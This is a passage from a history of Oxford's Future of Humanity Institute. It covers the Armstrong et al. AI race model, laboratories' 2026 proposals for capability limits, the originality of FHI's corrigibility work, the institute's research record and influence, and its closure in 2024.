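| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
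|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

The first row is the easiest to work out. If all *n* teams know nothing, they choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε gains ε/μ in its chance of winning, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

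s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n).

With five teams and full enmity, that is 2/5 = 0.4. With two teams the formula gives 1, so they take every precaution.

Information about the teams' relative strength does harm because it leads some of them to take risks. A team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues classed this as one of Bostrom's information hazards.

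When skill matters little and enmity is low, however, letting teams know everyone's capability can be safer than letting them know only their own. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, it lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

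The model assumes a single race with a single winner, in which every team dislikes every other equally and knows exactly how much risk all of them are taking. Armstrong and colleagues suggested relaxing several of these assumptions. The model also omits regulators and customers who might punish carelessness, and it treats safety only as a hindrance, though a developer may need reliable methods of control to build anything useful. The model does explain how careful people could end up in a reckless race, but because of these simplifications its percentages are not forecasts of the real danger.

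### The laboratories' proposals of 2026

Late in 2026, leading AI companies began to discuss ways out of such a race. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" on capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported such limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

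The race model shows why rivals might want such an agreement. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.2. If both promised full safety and kept to it, the leader would win and get 1, and the rival would get 0.5, so both would be better off. But the rival could break its promise, cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and get nearly 0.8. The agreement holds only if the teams can check on each other or punish cheating.

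A shared measure could help with the checking. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures gives "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. In the model, that kind of openness can make a race more dangerous, but the model's teams can't make agreements. Openness is much easier to defend as part of an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

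Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's figures on 4 December but saw problems with using them as a limit. Perplexity leaves out much of what makes an AI system capable, and developers could easily game it. A limit would also push them towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that perplexity doesn't cover. In terms of the race model, teams would keep racing in whatever areas the agreement didn't measure.

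The size of the lead matters in practice too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this a substantial delay, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). No company or country has a lead that long, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies had asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such an agreement (*Pacing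 the Frontier*, 2026).

Altman and Brockman also think competition helps prevent a concentration of power, a benefit the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. Merging them all into one would end the race, but it would also remove the rivals that could keep that team in check.

### How original were these papers?

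The worry behind these papers goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people could not interfere with a machine once they had started it, they had better be sure its purpose was the one they really wanted. In his 2010 report, Armstrong wrote that a threat of destruction might not stop an AI from misbehaving, citing Yudkowsky and FHI's own paper on oracle AI, which was still unpublished.

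Armstrong can reasonably be credited with the formula itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* traces utility indifference to his report, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists indifference among the main approaches to keeping an AI correctable. Because the proposal was exact, other researchers could show precisely where it failed, which would have been hard with a general call for obedient machines.

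FHI has a weaker claim to have originated value learning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) cites Dewey for the idea that an agent could learn its utility function, but Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had published methods in 2000 for working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. Yudkowsky's 2001 design for a Friendly AI also treated what programmers said as evidence about the right goals. Dewey's contribution was to state the idea for a general agent that maximises expected utility, and he did so before FHI employed him.

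Economists had been modelling patent races since the 1970s, so the structure of *Racing to the Precipice* was partly familiar. Its new element was a winner who could bring disaster on everyone. FHI shares the credit for the paper because Shulman contributed to it while he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, according to MIRI's *New Paper*. The three others who wrote *Corrigibility* also worked at MIRI.

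## How was the institute judged, and what grew out of it?

At first FHI measured its success largely by counting publications. In its first achievements report, which covered the period to July 2007, it counted 83 published papers, articles and chapters, 32 papers in preparation, and 20 reprints and translations. In the next report, for 2008 to 2010, it highlighted 22 journal articles and three books. It counted the hardback and paperback of *Human Enhancement* as two of those books, and the third was a paperback of *Anthropic Bias*, which Bostrom had first published in 2002.

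Kaj Sotala, who later studied AI predictions with Armstrong, tried a more demanding test in 2011. To decide where to donate, he compared what FHI and the Singularity Institute had produced with their money between 2008 and 2010.

| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 22 | 15 |
| Citations of those papers | 59 | 1 |
| Income | About $711,000 (October 2008 to October 2009) | $426,000 (2008), $628,000 (2009) |

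The two also had about the same number of full-time staff for part of this time. Sotala concluded that FHI's record looked "a lot more impressive overall", though less focused on AI.

FHI's lead in citations depended heavily on one paper. *Cognitive Enhancement* had 39 of the 59 citations, helped by a draft that had been on Bostrom's website since 2006. *Probing the Improbable* had five, and the other 20 articles had 15 between them. By this measure, FHI's academic reputation came mostly from its work on human enhancement, a subject it was about to leave.

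Sotala doubted that the citation counts meant much. They came from Google Scholar, which includes self-citations, and the newest papers had barely had time to attract readers. The counts also left out most of what the Singularity Institute had done. Yudkowsky had written about a million words of online essays on rationality, and Sotala thought these might have more influence than all the papers from both groups. LessWrong, which opened in 2009, had received over a million visitors by the end of 2010.

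FHI's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, which wasn't on the institute's list of highlighted articles, had 15 citations at the time. Google Scholar now shows hundreds for the roadmap and for *Cognitive Enhancement*. Frey and Osborne's 2013 study of jobs has more than 10,000, by far the most of any work from FHI's early years, although it had little to do with humanity's survival.

### Press and policy

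In early 2013 two articles introduced FHI to a much wider public. In *Omens*, a long essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Andersen wrote that Bostrom had a reputation as "a doomsday prophet for the empirical set". He thought a futuristic think tank would fit better in Silicon Valley or Shanghai than in Oxford, but he took the institute's ideas seriously and let the researchers explain them. To show that a small advantage in intelligence can become decisive, Armstrong told him that humans are only slightly more intelligent than chimpanzees, yet humans number seven billion and chimpanzees are endangered.

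The second article, BBC News' *How are humans going to become extinct?*, appeared on 24 April, and Bostrom was due to discuss it on two BBC radio programmes that night. It reported his view that humanity would probably survive pandemics and natural disasters, and that new technologies were more worrying because people have "no track record of surviving" them. It also said that the year before, academics had published more papers on snowboarding than on human extinction, much like Bostrom's complaint about the dung fly in 2002. The journalist quoted three FHI researchers and the astronomer Lord Rees, who was planning a similar centre at Cambridge, but nobody who doubted them. The article is good evidence that FHI could interest the public, but the journalist didn't test FHI's arguments.

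According to Sandberg, FHI never had trouble getting publicity and often worried about having too much. Interviews took time, and one misunderstanding in the press could lead to others.

FHI's influence on governments is harder to judge. Its report for 2008 to 2010 listed 23 organisations and events that Bostrom or Sandberg had advised, including Britain's Home Office, the World Economic Forum and an American intelligence research agency. When prospective donors asked about this in November 2012, Armstrong said that officials and military people would "nod wisely and ask pertinent questions", but that FHI wasn't sure how much policy had changed as a result. The military seemed more interested than ordinary civil servants and politicians.

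Armstrong's answer is more informative than the list, because the list doesn't show whether anyone followed the advice. Clearer signs of political attention came later. In 2021, for example, the British prime minister quoted Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* in a speech to the United Nations.

### What FHI started, and what it helped

The closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) website says the institute was involved in the beginnings of effective altruism, AI alignment and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a central moral priority. Sandberg is more careful about credit, writing that FHI was often not the only early group working on a topic and that many of its outside associates did "the lion's share of field building".

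Credit for LessWrong is hard to divide between FHI and the Singularity Institute, which both claimed the forum as an achievement. FHI had supported *Overcoming Bias*, the blog from which LessWrong grew, and by 2012 it was one of LessWrong's three sponsors. Sotala credited the Singularity Institute because Yudkowsky had largely created the forum and Sotala couldn't tell what FHI had contributed. That seems fair for LessWrong, but FHI deserves more credit for the earlier blog, where Yudkowsky gained an audience by writing alongside established academics.

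FHI's part in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge is easier to identify. Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started it in 2012, and Bostrom became an adviser. FHI's manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, did much of the work of setting it up and became its first executive director.

FHI gave CSER a capable organiser in Ó hÉigeartaigh and an example to follow, but CSER's founders and board decided much of what it became. Ó hÉigeartaigh later recalled that he took the job somewhat reluctantly, with Bostrom's encouragement. He was a junior researcher answering to a board of professors, most of whom had not worked in the field and saw it quite differently. When he thought of resigning in 2015, Bostrom persuaded him to stay.

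Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge 10% of their income to effective charities, was even more loosely connected to the institute. Ord started it with William MacAskill, then a graduate student named Will Crouch. The two met for coffee in a graveyard in 2009 and, according to Ough, talked for five hours about how much people should give and where. Ord was originally concerned with global poverty. The philosopher Peter Singer had persuaded him with the argument that if you would ruin your coat to save a drowning child, you should also give the price of the coat to save a child far away.

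None of this depended on FHI's research. Ord's work on global health showed that some programmes do many times more good than others for the same money, so a donor who chooses badly can lose nearly all the good a donation could have done. The effective altruism movement grew from this kind of comparison. FHI contributed more later, when its work on existential risk helped turn the attention of many of the movement's members to the distant future. The movement in turn influenced FHI's choice of topics and later provided much of its funding.

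The Centre for the Governance of AI is the organisation that most clearly grew out of FHI, although it was founded after the period covered here. The political scientist Allan Dafoe started it as a programme inside FHI in 2017, and it became FHI's largest team. It left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg says it did so to escape the philosophy faculty's administrative restrictions.

People who know this work well disagree about its value. Ough thinks the study of AI governance would have arisen without FHI, but later and with fewer trained people. Carla Cremer, the former FHI researcher who criticised its approach to existential risk, told him that much of its research was of low quality and may have made global risks harder to understand. Seth Baum, who works at another catastrophic-risk institute, considered some of FHI's AI forecasts outdated but credited Bostrom with supporting his public claims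 with serious research.

FHI's warnings may also have made building powerful AI more attractive. Sam Altman praised *Superintelligence* in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, and Ough suggests that people like him might have been less aware of AI's potential without Bostrom's vivid descriptions. Nobody can say how much the book influenced them. Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to judge whether FHI had been good for the world.

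### Did the closure begin in the early years?

At a 2019 brainstorming session about what might destroy FHI, many of its staff suggested some version of trouble with the administration, although critics joked that the institute had failed to foresee its own end. The faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

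Sandberg describes these years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One FHI administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. But Sandberg also blames FHI for not investing enough in university politics, repeatedly misjudging how colleagues elsewhere would take its messages, and keeping its informal structure after outgrowing it.

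Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI from 2011, puts more of the blame on Bostrom. Ough's history of the institute quotes him as saying that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In online comments after the closure, he said Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty was probably the biggest single cause. He admired Bostrom's refusal to compromise on ideas, but thought many of the fights were about things that didn't affect the research, such as fonts and expensive cups.

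Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an example from his first year, when FHI staff regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the man once a month and found that nearly everything FHI wanted was possible if it followed the right procedure or told the right person. When it didn't, it made extra work for him. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

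Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is the best evidence that the trouble began early, since the hostility already existed in 2011. It also suggests that the closure wasn't inevitable, because one manager improved the relationship by holding regular meetings. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that frustration may colour his view. Another former staff member, who dealt with the faculty for three and a half years, divides the blame differently.

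Some of the later difficulties followed from how FHI was set up. Because it belonged to the philosophy faculty, it found it almost impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines. It also relied on contracts of two or three years, partly because dismissing anyone at Oxford was so difficult. Sandberg estimates that only about 30% of the people it hired were offered an extension. If the average contract lasted two and a half years and everyone else had to be replaced, a staff of 13, FHI's size at the end of 2013, would need

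13 / 2.5 × 0.7 ≈ 4 new appointments a year.

The institute had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, which would put the number at about 11. A system that gave a small group flexibility therefore created a lot of work for the faculty once the group grew.

Bostrom's way of working also caused problems. He protected his researchers from administration and spent little time on it himself, which helped them think but left others to maintain relations with Oxford. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that it set FHI back by about a year.

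Other causes were more recent. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became faculty chair in 2018. FHI also asked its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the university's vice-chancellor for more independence, a request Oxford apparently resented. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated his 1996 email. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, but by then FHI had been without its director for months.

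Oxford has said very little about why it closed the institute. Bostrom reports being told that the university lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him. The only explanation in its public statement is that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. Oxford also acknowledged FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field".

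The subject matter alone probably wasn't the problem. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional academic style, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new AI laboratory there that promised "big-picture thinking".

When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the same statement, and Timpson declined to comment. Oxford has not publicly explained why the faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020, or why the two sides couldn't settle their differences over the next three years. FHI's staff suspected the faculty of sabotaging a plan to move the institute to the physics faculty, but they have published no proof. Nearly all the detailed accounts of the dispute come from people who worked at FHI.
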